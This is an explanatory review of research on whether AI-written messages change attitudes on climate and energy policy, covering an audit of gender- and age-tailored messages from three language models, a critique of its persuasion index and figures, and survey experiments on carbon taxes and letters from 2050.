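# Persuasion on climate and energy policy by AI-written messages

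## What is being tested, and how is a change of attitude measured?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text in reply to an instruction called a prompt. The prompt can name a side, so the same model will argue for oil drilling or for wind farms within seconds. Since late 2022, political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on whether reading such arguments changes people's minds. Only a small part of that work concerns climate and energy. In *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for publications on AI, climate change and communication together, and kept 57 of the 976 they found. They describe the evidence on how organisations use AI to communicate about climate as limited and uneven. Much of the evidence on AI persuasion about energy therefore comes from experiments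 on other issues, such as gun control or smoking bans.

### Two messages and their labels

GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, wrote two messages of about fifty words each for men aged 25 to 44. The first, for men in the Southwest of the United States, says that "Supporting oil, gas, and coal means securing energy independence, powering industry, and creating jobs", and ends by asking them to choose "pro-energy" for the sake of a stronger country. The second, for men in the Midwest, says that "renewables offer sustainable jobs, strengthen local economies, and preserve our stunning landscapes". Both come from *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), which audited the wording of such messages and involved no readers.

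Islam's prompt opens with a one-line definition of each side, followed by an instruction to write a fifty-word message. It has blanks for the theme, the reader's age, gender and region, and the side to argue for. Changing what goes in the blanks is enough to get the opposite argument from the same model. The side named in the prompt is the message's *stance*, and a message that a model writes to argue for an assigned side is a stance-conditioned message. The *theme*, which some researchers call a frame, is the value or concern on which the argument is based: patriotism in the first message, the environment in the second. Islam lists five themes for the fossil-fuel side and six for the renewable side, and only the economy is on both lists. Patriotism and human health are on different lists, so comparing messages on those two themes in that collection also means comparing arguments for opposite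 sides.

Islam uses "pro-energy" to mean support for oil, gas, coal and fracking. The term is loaded, because wind turbines and solar panels produce energy too. "Clean energy" is also somewhat flattering. The pair of names suggests two separate camps, but some people belong to both. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, found in April 2026 that 77% of conservative Republican voters supported drilling and mining for fossil fuels on public land and 48% supported wind and solar power there, so at least a quarter of the group must support both. The terms are worth keeping only because the research uses them.

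### The policies, and how Americans divide over them

An experiment on persuasion needs to ask people about a specific policy, because a position like "pro-energy" is too vague for a survey question. In this field, the policy could be a carbon tax (a charge in proportion to the carbon dioxide a fuel gives off), subsidies for renewable power, fracking (cracking underground rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas), a local wind farm, or a phase-out of gas stoves and gas heating.

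On most of these, party is a strong guide to opinion. *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Counting independents with the party they lean towards, 71% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats said fossil fuels should have priority over wind and solar. Asked about federal policy, 44% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats said the government should encourage wind and solar production, while 62% and 18% said it should encourage oil and gas drilling. Much of this gap is new, as 65% of Republicans wanted renewables to come first in 2020. Republican support for more fracking also rose, from 56% in 2020 to 69% in Pew's *Americans’ Views on Energy at the Start of Trump’s Second Term* (2025).

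Support also varies with ideology within each party. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 80% of liberal Democrats and 23% of conservative Republicans supported wind farms in their own area, with the moderates of both parties in between. The closest figure for gas in buildings is older. Morning Consult's *Amid the GOP’s Gas Stove Crusade* (2023) found that 56% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans would support a ban on natural gas in new construction where they live. Supporters of the two parties were about equally likely to cook with gas, so gas stove use does not explain the disagreement.

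Support for a carbon tax depends on how it is described. A poll by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, and the polling centre AP-NORC (2025) found that 56% of Americans support taxing companies for their carbon emissions, while fewer than half would accept a monthly carbon fee on their own energy use. EPIC's *About half of Americans view climate and energy policy as very important* reports that only 38% would pay even one dollar. An experiment on "a carbon tax" measures opinion of the description its participants read, so two experiments that describe the tax differently are not studying quite the same policy.

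Opinion may still be open to change. In the 2025 edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind*, 28% of registered voters said they could easily change their mind about global warming.

### The experiment, step by step

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, used a design that is now common. Participants first read a short explanation of a policy (a carbon tax, for some participants in one experiment) and rated their support for it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a text to read. Some got a persuasive message written by a language model, while the control group got a text on an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. Afterwards, everyone rated their support for the policy again.

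Participants are assigned a text at random so that the groups are alike on average in party, age, prior opinion and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If people chose their own text, those already warming to a carbon tax might pick the argument for it, and their later answers would be little evidence of the argument's effect. With random assignment, a difference between the groups afterwards comes from the text or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

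Take an invented example with three groups, all of which start at an average of 50:

| Text that the group read | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 50 | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain factual summary of the policy | 50 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| AI-written message for the policy | 50 | 54 | 4 |

The people who read the message moved by 4 points. The control group, which read no argument, moved by half a point, perhaps because seeing the question a second time made some people a little more generous. The *treatment effect* is the change due to the message, which is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 points.

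A study without a control group would have reported the 4. The error is small here, but it could be larger. Pew ran its March 2026 survey a few weeks into a US military conflict with Iran, while petrol prices were climbing. If researchers had measured support for drilling before and after those weeks, the whole sample might have shifted, and without a control group they would have attributed the shift to their message.

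Compared with the factual summary, the message gains only 54 − 52.5 = 1.5 points, because most of its effect came from telling people about the policy, which the summary also does. Both 3.5 and 1.5 are correct. A campaign whose readers would otherwise have seen nothing on the subject would want to know the larger figure. The smaller one is closer to what persuasive writing adds to information, so it should matter more to a critic worried about manipulation. If one study reports 3.5 and another reports 1.5, but the gains were measured against different texts, the figures don't show that the first model is more persuasive. Comparisons with human writers also need a control group, because "no difference" between an AI-written and a human-written message may mean that both worked or that neither did.

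Why ask for support beforehand at all, if random assignment already makes the groups alike? The reason is precision. People differ enormously in where they stand on a carbon tax, and those differences swamp a shift of a few points. Bai and colleagues therefore estimated the effect with a regression, which in its simplest form is

support after = *a* + *b* × (support before) + *T* × (1 for message readers, 0 for the control group) + error

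where *T* is the treatment effect. Suppose that the example had 500 people in each group, that individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, and that first and second answers correlated at 0.9. From the second answers alone, the 95% confidence interval around the 3.5 would run from about −0.2 to 7.2, which leaves open whether the message did anything. With the first answers in the equation it narrows to about 1.9 to 5.1. The same people and the same message now give a usable result.

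A *point* here is one step on the support scale, not a percentage point as in opinion polls. An average effect of 3.5 points could mean that every reader moved by 3.5, or that one in ten moved by 35 and the rest did not move. The average does not measure how many people went from opposing the policy to supporting it, and it cannot be compared directly with the 54-percentage-point gap between the parties on fossil fuels.

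### What counts as persuasion

Support for a policy is an attitude, which researchers measure separately from beliefs, intentions and behaviour. "A carbon tax would raise my heating bill" is a belief, "I support a carbon tax" is an attitude, and "I would sign a petition for it" is an intention. Signing the petition is behaviour. A message can change one of these without changing another. For example, a reader may come to accept that wind power is cheap and still not want turbines on a nearby ridge.

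Far fewer people act on global warming than say they would. In the 2025 Yale and George Mason survey, 56% of registered voters said they would sign a petition about global warming if a person they liked and respected asked them to, but only 15% had signed one in the past year. A third said they would contact government officials, and 8% had. Lack of opportunity explains some of this gap, since 80% said that nobody had ever asked them to contact an official. Still, saying you would sign a petition is much easier than signing one, so an experiment that asks only about intention doesn't measure behaviour.

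*Perceived persuasiveness* is how convincing readers say a message is. It is easy to collect, because it takes only one question after the text. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the experimental literature up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues class it as a proxy, which can hint at persuasion without showing that any opinion changed. For example, someone whose support for wind farms is already 95 out of 100 may call a message in favour of them excellent but have almost no room to move, while an opponent may find the same text irritating and still move from 10 to 14. Bai and colleagues likewise note that several earlier studies asked only what readers thought of AI-written messages, and that a better opinion of a message does not necessarily bring a change of attitude.

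### Obliging participants and analyses chosen in advance

Participants state their support for a carbon tax, read an enthusiastic paragraph about carbon taxes, and then answer the same question again. Many will guess what the study is about, and some will give the answer they think the researcher wants. Psychologists call the result a *demand effect*. The control group does not remove it, because a page on the history of skiing gives no hint of which answer the researcher wants. If message readers in the example added one point out of politeness, the real effect would be 2.5 points rather than the measured 3.5.

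Researchers can partly guard against participants giving the answers they think are wanted. Bai and colleagues did not tell participants who had written the messages, which kept them from reacting to the idea of a machine author but did not hide which position the text favoured. Most experiments in the survey by Noels and colleagues give each person only one kind of text, because people who see several can compare them and work out the purpose more easily. Asking again weeks later helps somewhat if the wish to oblige fades faster than a real change of mind, but such follow-ups are rare. Comparing two messages that argue for the same policy reduces the problem more than comparing a message with an unrelated text, because both groups feel similar pressure to oblige and most of its effect cancels out.

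The other weakness is that researchers can pick out chance findings from many results. A survey experiment may cover several policies and outcomes, with separate results for men and women, old and young, and each party. If a message had no effect and researchers ran twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" finding would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Preregistration* guards against this. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated record of their questions and planned analysis, so that readers can tell which tests were planned and which were found by searching the data. It does not fix demand effects or a badly worded question. Bai and colleagues preregistered their research questions and analysis strategy for all three of their experiments, but they label their analysis of how party identity altered the effects as exploratory, so it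 deserves less weight than their main result.

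## What do language models write when told to argue for fossil fuels or for clean energy?

Judging by the published examples, language models write short, upbeat campaign advertisements and tailor the wording to the reader named in the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from the audit in which Islam had GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 write 1,320 fifty-word messages for and against fossil fuels. All three models date from 2024 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The audit measured only the wording of the messages, not whether they would persuade a reader.

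### Eleven themes taken from real advertising

Each pro-energy prompt specified one of five themes: the economy, climate solutions, pragmatism, patriotism, or opposition to climate policy. The climate solutions theme presents oil and gas as part of the answer to climate change, and the pragmatism theme is mainly about affordable, reliable energy. Each clean-energy prompt specified one of six themes: the economy, future generations, the environment, human health, animals, or support for climate policy.

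Islam took the list of themes from earlier work on real advertisements. *Analysis of Climate Campaigns on Social Media using Bayesian Model Averaging* (Islam, Zhang and Goldwasser, 2023) used such themes to identify which side a Facebook advertisement about climate was on. A follow-up by Islam and Dan Goldwasser, *Discovering Latent Themes in Social Media Messaging* (2024), found that individual advertisers changed themes between regions of the United States. ExxonMobil's advertisements in the Northeast were about affordable, reliable energy, while those in other regions were about jobs, wages and community growth. The Consumer Energy Alliance, a pro-energy advocacy group, focused on the economy in the Midwest and on climate solutions in the Southeast. Clean-energy advertisers also varied their themes by region. For example, the wind and solar developer Apex Clean Energy promoted green consumer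 choices and sustainable transport in the West, though these were not its main themes elsewhere. Naming a region and a theme in a prompt therefore follows what advertisers already do.

The models usually take the theme quite literally. Mistral's patriotic message for men in the Southwest describes a country "powered by black gold". Llama's animal-themed messages include the phrases "paws for a greener future" for women over 65 and "roar like lions" for men aged 45 to 64.

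Llama also sometimes wrote about the wrong kind of energy. Although the prompt says that "pro-energy" means fossil fuels, one message to older women recommends Pro-Energy for "mobility and reduced fatigue", and another tells young men that pro-energy habits "will supercharge your life". At least three of the eight Llama excerpts that Islam printed are about personal vigour rather than fuel. Islam chose the excerpts from the extremes of a scoring scale, so three in eight is not an estimate of how often this happened. These messages were scored like all the others, so some of the text counted as pro-energy does not argue for fossil fuels.

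### One message for each combination

Each model wrote 440 messages, one for each combination of eleven themes, eight audiences and five US regions. The audiences were men and women in four age groups (18–24, 25–44, 45–64, and 65 and over). Of the 440 messages, 200 argue for fossil fuels and 240 for clean energy.

This design is good for comparing audiences because every message to men has a counterpart for women with the same age group, region, side and theme. A difference between the 220 messages to men and the 220 to women therefore can't come from a different mix of topics. But each prompt was used only once. A model usually gives different text when it gets the same prompt twice, and these data can't show how different. Any single pair of messages might differ by chance, so only the averages are informative.

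The audit tests whether the models word messages differently for men and women, or for young and old people, when arguing the same side. The averages below combine both sides, and Islam reports no separate scores for pro-energy and clean-energy messages, so the audit doesn't show whether the models argue more forcefully for fossil fuels or for clean energy.

### Scoring how forceful a message is

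To compare the messages, Islam devised the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI), which has three parts:

agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) ÷ (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)

certainty = (certainty words − hedges) ÷ (certainty words + hedges)

PBI = agency + certainty + 0.1 × number of commands

A high-agency verb presents its subject as active and in control, and a low-agency verb presents it as passive. The agency ratings come from Connotation Frames, a word list other researchers had used to study film characters. Certainty words include "will", "must" and "definitely", while hedges include "might", "could" and "perhaps". Agency and certainty scores each range from −1 to 1.

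One of GPT-4o's messages to women over 65 shows how the scoring works. It asks the reader to "embrace a brighter future", says that renewable energy "means cleaner air and better health" and that "we can ensure a sustainable world", and ends with "Join us today!" Agency is −1 because the scoring found at least one low-agency verb, apparently "means", and no high-agency verb. Certainty is also −1 because "can" is on the list of hedges and the message has no certainty word. The two commands, "embrace" and "join", add 0.2. The PBI is therefore −1 − 1 + 0.2 = −1.8, the value Islam printed.

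This message is hardly hedged or deferential, though Islam reads a negative score on the index as a sign of one or the other. "We can ensure a sustainable world" is a confident slogan that counts as hedged only because "can" is on the list of hedges. Changing "can" to "will" would raise the message's score from −1.8 to 0.2, and that 2-point shift is almost nine times the average gap between GPT-4o's messages to men and to women. A fifty-word text contains few words that the index counts, so one verb or one "can" often decides the result, whereas an extra command barely matters.

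The word matching is also crude. The printed examples highlight some nouns as verbs, including "trips" in "fishing trips", "waves" in a list with sun and wind, and "issues" in a phrase about respiratory issues. "Shall" is on the list of certainty words, so the question "Shall we?" probably gave one message a perfect certainty score.

Islam checked that the index does not just measure how positive a message sounds. Its correlation with a standard score of positive and negative tone was between −0.05 and 0.11 for the three models. But this isn't evidence that people find a high-scoring message more forceful, and the audit had no human ratings of forcefulness to compare with the index.

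### Men and women

The table gives average scores for the 220 messages to women and the 220 to men. The last column is the probability of a PBI gap at least this large if the model treated both audiences alike.

| Model | Certainty: women / men | Commands per message: women / men | PBI: women / men | p-value for PBI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 / −0.06 | 2.35 / 2.20 | 0.33 / 0.56 | 0.002 |
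| Llama-3.3 | −0.32 / −0.18 | 2.17 / 2.10 | −0.01 / 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | −0.26 / −0.14 | 2.30 / 2.10 | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.41 |

Certainty was higher in messages to men for all three models, with p-values below 0.004. The overall PBI gap was significant for GPT-4o and Llama but not for Mistral. Islam ran twelve tests (three components and the index, for each of three models), and a strict correction for that many tests lowers the usual 5% threshold to about 0.4%. The three certainty gaps and GPT-4o's PBI gap remain significant at that threshold, but Llama's PBI gap does not.

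GPT-4o's averages are equivalent to 41 more hedged messages than certain ones among the 220 to women, and 14 more among the 220 to men, so the difference in certainty affects perhaps one message in eight. Much of that difference may come from the word "can", which counts as a hedge. If the models write "together, we can" more often to women, those messages will score as less certain while sounding just as confident. This is only a guess, because Islam doesn't break the hedges down by word.

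The rest of the index offers little evidence that men get more forceful text. Agency was significantly higher for men only with GPT-4o, and slightly lower with the other two models. Women got more commands from all three models, though the difference was significant only for Mistral.

Emotion scores also differ by the gender of the intended reader. An automatic classifier scored each message for 27 emotions plus "neutral". Among messages about future generations, Llama's scored 0.31 for caring when written to women and 0.15 when written to men, while GPT-4o's scored 0.31 for approval when written to women and 0.39 when written to men. Islam reported 25 gender differences that were significant at the 5% level, across two themes and three models. If all 28 labels were tested for each theme and model, that is 25 out of 168 tests, where chance alone would give about eight. Some of the differences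 are therefore probably real, although many are tiny, such as a sadness score of 0.002 against 0.001.

Many of the words most typical of messages to one gender are forms of address. In Llama's messages, the nouns most typical of text for men include "guy", "dude" and "bro", and those for women include "sister", "lady" and "belle". Such words are unsurprising when the prompt names the reader's gender. "Wallet" and "patriot" on the men's list and "mother" on the women's are more interesting because they suggest different reasons for supporting the same policy.

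### Young and old

The three models don't share a pattern by age. GPT-4o's average PBI was highest for people aged 45 to 64 (0.57) and lowest for those over 65 (0.34). Llama's scores also peaked at 45 to 64, but the difference from the over-65s could easily be chance. Mistral's average was highest for the over-65s (0.32) and lowest for those aged 45 to 64 (0.10), a gap that just misses significance. No model wrote its most forceful messages for young adults, so the audit's own index doesn't support Islam's general conclusion that younger audiences get more assertive text.

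All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to any other age group. Within a theme, the emotions in the messages also varied with the reader's age. Between Llama's economic messages to young adults and those to over-65s, the optimism score fell from 0.27 to 0.17 and the caring score rose from 0.26 to 0.41. GPT-4o's patriotic messages expressed more admiration when addressed to older readers, but there were only ten messages per age group.

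Islam also reports that the models use warmer words, such as "kind" and "caring", for older people. This comes from a separate set of 16 messages per model with no theme or region, which leaves only four per age group. Islam defines each figure as an odds ratio that compares one age group with the other three, so a ratio above 1 means that the group gets more of these words than the rest. But the printed ratios for warmth are above 1 for all four age groups in all three models, and those for coldness are all below 1. The four groups can't all be above the rest or all below it, so the printed numbers can't be the ratios Islam defines, and it would be unwise to rely on them.

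### Why the averages do not add up

The PBI is a sum, so a group's average PBI should equal the sum of its average components, but the printed averages don't. For GPT-4o's messages to men, average agency is 0.60, average certainty is −0.06 and the commands contribute 0.22, which adds up to 0.76, but the printed average is 0.56. For Llama's messages to women, the components add up to 0.55, but the printed average is −0.01. The version Islam published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026 has the same figures.

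The likely cause is messages with no agency verbs. If a message contains neither kind of verb, the agency formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. Elsewhere in the audit, Islam lists how many messages had an agency score: 298 of 440 for GPT-4o, 241 for Mistral and only 70 for Llama. Suppose that the agency averages leave out the unscored messages, but the PBI counts their agency as 0. GPT-4o's messages to men would then work out as follows, if 149 of the 220 had a score:

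0.60 × 149 ÷ 220 − 0.06 + 0.22 ≈ 0.56

That is the printed figure, and the same rule reproduces the other five averages by gender. Islam does not say how many of the scored messages were for men and how many for women, so that split has to be chosen to fit, but a single choice per model gets two averages right. The rule also reproduces the twelve averages by age group to within rounding, and the numbers of scored messages it implies add up to 298, 241 and 70. The rule is inferred from the printed tables, not stated by Islam, but a coincidence seems very unlikely.

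If it is right, the main finding on certainty still holds, because every message had a certainty score, but the agency results are much weaker than they look, especially for Llama. Five in six of Llama's messages have no agency score, so its index is almost entirely certainty and commands. Its largest age difference, an average agency of 0.86 for people aged 45 to 64 against 0.31 for the over-65s, would rest on about 21 and 26 messages out of 110 each. The choice of rule even affects whether men or women score higher. Adding up Llama's printed components would put women slightly above men, but the printed index puts men higher.

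### Advertisements and posts by people

The audit included no messages written by people, so it can't show whether these models stereotype their readers more than an advertising agency would. Real climate advertisements do contain clues to their intended audience. In *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs* (2024), Islam and Goldwasser had language models guess whom such advertisements were aimed at. The guesses were right 88.55% of the time overall, 94.92% for advertisements aimed at women and 85.10% for those aimed at men. Accuracy varied more between age groups. Accuracy this high by gender means that advertisers were already varying their content for women and men, and the models in the audit may have learned to do the same from similar text.

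Sudhoff, Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds*, collected climate advertisements on Meta's platforms and climate posts on the social network Bluesky from July 2024 to September 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 17,026 advertisements and 19,182 posts. Software grouped texts with similar meanings, and a language model gave each group a short label. Because nobody supplied themes beforehand, these groups are a useful check on the list of themes from 2023.

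The largest themes found mainly in advertisements were "Solar incentive urgency", "Grassroots solar empowerment" and "Offshore wind momentum". On Bluesky, the theme "Corporate climate sabotage" covered 5,599 posts, or about 29% of the sample, and other themes included "Greenwashing exposed" and "Anti-capitalist resistance". The advertisements were more positive in tone and focused more on solutions, while the posts focused more on crisis and science.

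Islam's eleven themes clearly resemble those in the advertisements more than those in the Bluesky posts. Most offer the reader a benefit or something to protect, and none is about blaming companies, the most common theme among Bluesky users. A model prompted with these themes will produce text that resembles a paid campaign and leaves out the angriest part of the public argument. Generating posts that could pass for those of ordinary Bluesky users would require different prompts.

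Matching the lists item by item is harder because Islam's themes are mostly reasons, such as health or patriotism, while many of the newer study's labels are subjects, such as "Pro-solar advocacy" or "Propane advocacy". An advertisement for solar panels might appeal to thrift, patriotism or concern for grandchildren. "Energy cost alarm" fits the economy theme, "Clean air advocacy" is close to health, and "Save the pollinators" is close to animals. None of the 47 advertisement labels mentions patriotism, but patriotic appeals could well appear under other labels.

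Several of the advertising themes have no counterpart in Islam's list because they concern elections. Examples are "Climate voter mobilization" and "Anti-Harris energy attack", which refers to Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate. In the 30 days after that election, the five advertising themes with the largest changes all shrank, including clean-energy advocacy and oil-industry promotion. The Bluesky themes with the largest changes all grew. Because the themes in circulation depend on the political calendar, a fixed list will go out of date.

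The counts are approximate because people who checked a sample of the assigned labels judged about 67% to be correct on each platform. Bluesky's users are also not representative of the public, and Sudhoff and colleagues point out that the two platforms differ in many ways besides payment.

### Making messages equally forceful

Islam (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, tested whether a model can be trained not to write more assertively to men than to women, using messages of 70 to 140 words. The climate part used 240 combinations of audience, region and theme. All of its messages argued for climate action, and none argued for fossil fuels.

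In the main method, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, first wrote a message for each combination. A model then received pairs of messages that differed only in the reader's gender or age group. It was told to rewrite both with comparable tone, formality, emotion, certainty and pressure, while keeping each suited to its reader. In some versions the small model did the rewriting, and in others a larger Qwen model did. A filter kept only rewrites that reduced the PBI gap within the pair by a set amount, and a stricter filter also rejected rewrites that made other differences worse. Islam then trained the small model further on the rewrites that passed, so that its first drafts would be more even.

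For comparison, Islam also revised each message separately, with instructions to tone down excessive certainty, commands and stereotypes. The table shows the results for climate. "Fit to reader" is an automatic classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the messages remain personalised.

| Training | PBI gap between men and women | Formality gap | Fit to reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.071 | 0.954 |
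| Pairs, small model, PBI filter | 0.791 | 0.046 | 0.949 |
| Pairs, small model, stricter filter | 0.778 | 0.032 | 0.945 |
| Pairs, larger model, PBI filter | 0.818 | 0.015 | 0.929 |
| Pairs, larger model, stricter filter | 0.877 | 0.039 | 0.958 |
| Separate messages, larger model | 0.747 | 0.024 | 0.925 |

At best, training reduced the gap in forcefulness by only about 10%. The version that did this revised messages separately rather than in pairs, and it had the lowest score for fit to the reader. Rewriting in pairs with the larger model and the stricter filter made the gap wider than it was with no training. The gap in formality was easier to reduce. Every version in the table cut it by more than a third, and the best cut it by about four-fifths.

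The results may be modest partly because much of the gap did not come from gender. The starting gap of 0.833 is several times the 0.23 that separated GPT-4o's averages for men and women in the audit, but the newer figure appears to average the size of the difference within each pair, regardless of direction. Random variation between two texts therefore adds to it instead of cancelling out. Since one "can" may move the PBI by a whole point or more, two messages to the same reader would probably also differ a good deal. Islam again generated one message per combination, so there is no way to tell how much of the 0.833 would remain if the model ignored gender.

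Pairs worked better with a second small model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. When the larger Qwen model did the rewriting and the PBI filter was used, the gap between men and women fell from 0.976 to 0.773 (about 21%), and the fit to the reader hardly changed. But the formality gap grew from 0.051 to 0.085, and the models' word choices for men and women became more different. On messages about vaccination, the same recipe slightly widened Gemma's PBI gap. Islam concludes that no single method is best on every measure, and recommends checking several kinds of difference before choosing a method.

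## Does reading one AI-written message change views on climate and energy policy?

Reading one AI-written message can raise support for a policy by about two to four points out of 100, but little of the evidence concerns energy. The best-known experiments tested a carbon tax alongside three unrelated policies and averaged the results across all four. Experiments on climate alone have found effects ranging from no detectable gain to a fairly large one, depending on the message and what it was compared with.

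### A carbon tax among four policies

Bai and colleagues ran their three experiments on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that are now about four years old. The prompt asked for a 200- or 250-word message that could persuade a reader to agree with an idea, such as "The US should have a federal carbon tax." It didn't specify a theme or type of reader. The researchers generated 50 messages for a smoking ban in public places, 50 for a ban on assault weapons, and 15 for each of four other policies. Each participant in the AI group read one randomly chosen message, so the results don't depend on the quality of a single text.

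The table gives treatment effects in points, measured against an unrelated text, with 95% confidence intervals for the AI-written messages.

| Policy | Participants | AI-written messages | Lay-written messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 1,203 | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration | 1,610 | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | Not tested |

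The 3.15-point effect is an average over four policies, including the carbon tax. Only about 400 people, a quarter of the sample, answered questions on each policy, so the margin of error for the carbon tax alone would be roughly twice as large, at about 1.7 points in either direction. The average would also be 3.15 if the carbon tax messages had moved people by 1 point and the others by nearly 4. Bai and colleagues name the carbon tax among the policies on which the messages worked, but the size of that effect is less certain than the average.

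The experiment that included the carbon tax had no human-written persuasive messages, so the comparison with lay writers comes only from the smoking and gun experiments. The lay writers were recruited online, already supported the policy, and were competing for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message. The AI-written messages were 0.26 points more persuasive than theirs on smoking and 0.52 points less persuasive on guns, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

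Bai and colleagues also had 300 people in each of these two experiments pick the most persuasive of five AI-written messages. The chosen messages shifted views on smoking by 5.04 points and on guns by 2.35. Across both experiments, their effect was 0.94 points larger than that of unselected AI messages (p = 0.052), so human selection may make AI messages slightly more persuasive.

In the gun experiment, 94.4% of those who read an AI-written message thought a person had written it, almost the same share as for human-written messages. Readers still rated the AI authors as more logical, better informed and less angry, and the human authors as better at vivid storytelling.

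### Why Democrats moved more

In the smoking and gun experiments combined, the AI-written messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points more than strong Republicans (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.2). Since the average effect was about 2 to 4 points, strong Republicans probably hardly moved. Messages written by laypeople produced a gap of about 4 points, so the gap isn't unique to AI.

Democrats may be easier to persuade, or people of either party may be more open to arguments for something their own side already wants. If the second explanation is right, an AI-written case for more drilling would work best on Republicans. Bai and colleagues' data can't show which explanation is right because all six policies they tested lean left, although the smoking ban divides the parties much less than the others do.

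The AI-written messages also had more effect on people who already supported the policy, which fits the second explanation. Someone who started at 80 moved about 3 points more than someone who started at 20. However, the lay-written messages did not show this pattern, even though they also worked better on Democrats.

The sample in the carbon tax experiment matched the US population on gender, race and age, but it had 809 Democrats and only 333 Republicans. If Democrats changed their views more than Republicans did in this experiment too, the 3.15-point shift is too high for an evenly divided electorate.

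### Letters from 2050

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested a more emotional kind of message on US parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. GPT-4 wrote letters as if from 2050. One group got letters from an unnamed "Voice from the Future". Another got letters from their own child as an adult, using the name, age, gender and location the parent had supplied.

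Each parent could read two letters. One described life after the public had supported a package of climate policies, with solar panels on the buildings and forests growing back. The other described life after the public had rejected it, with smog, power cuts and fires. The child's letters described a wedding, held under newly planted trees in the first and indoors because of the bad air in the second.

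The control group could read about the same two futures in bulleted "status reports". The experiment therefore tested whether a personal story persuades better than a list of facts, not whether the letters persuade at all. The reports were hardly neutral, since they also linked adopting the policies to clean air and rejecting them to smog.

The table shows how the letter readers differed from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

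| Outcome | Letters from a stranger | Letters from own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people living in 2050 | +0.63 (0.47 to 0.79) | +0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) |
| Support for the policy package (1 to 7) | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity | +3 percentage points (−2 to 9) | +4 percentage points (−2 to 10) |

The package combined heavy taxes on coal and oil, subsidies for renewable and nuclear power, and several other measures, including higher income tax. Letter readers did not differ detectably from the control group on any of these policies when asked about each one separately.

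The letters could still have a small advantage. One step on a seven-point scale equals 16.7 points on a 0–100 scale, so the upper limits of the two intervals for policy support are about 3.0 and 2.3 points. Those limits are close to the whole effect Bai and colleagues found against an unrelated text. Powdthavee and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, which made their estimates less precise.

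Many parents also did not open both texts. The preregistered analysis includes only the 1,654 who did, out of the 2,422 who passed the quality checks. Of these, 659 were in the control group, 515 received the stranger's letters and 480 received the child's. If the groups started out equal in size, about four in five people opened both lists but only about three in five opened both letters, so the groups may no longer be alike. Parents willing to read two long letters about climate probably care more about it than average, which should have favoured the letters, yet the letters still showed no advantage.

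Greater empathy did not bring more support. In the researchers' exploratory analysis, each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support. If empathy had caused that support, a rise of 0.63 would have added about 0.33 points. Doubt about the good future may have cancelled the gain. Letter readers thought that future less likely than the control group did, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's, perhaps because a cheerful letter about butterflies and vertical farms is harder to believe than a dry list. A simpler explanation is that the people who feel most for future generations already support climate policy, in which case raising empathy need not raise support.

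Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, found a similar gap on other issues. Their participants wrote a story with an AI system about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert-written story, this made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but attitudes moved by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding and 0.54 on satellites. People who already knew about science funding hardly changed their attitudes to it. Most Americans are familiar with climate change, so vivid stories may also have little effect on their attitudes to it.

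### Larger and smaller effects

The most direct test of an energy policy found a much larger effect. *Utilizing Generative AI to Boost Public Support for Carbon Pricing* tested a three-minute AI-generated presentation in an experiment with 348 US adults. The presentation, read aloud by an AI voice, matched its argument to values such as freedom, religion or family. Attitudes to carbon pricing improved by 0.34 standard deviations, and by 0.42 among Republicans. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.34 is about 10 points, three times the average that Bai and colleagues found.

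The sample was small, though. Assuming two equal groups and no adjustment for earlier answers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.34 would run from about 0.13 to 0.55, and the Republican figure would be even less certain. The presentation also combined tailoring, narration and moving content, so the gain can't be credited to the text alone. Willingness to donate to a group that campaigns for carbon pricing rose by 14 to 20 percentage points, but the donation was hypothetical. With real money at stake, the letters from 2050 made no detectable difference.

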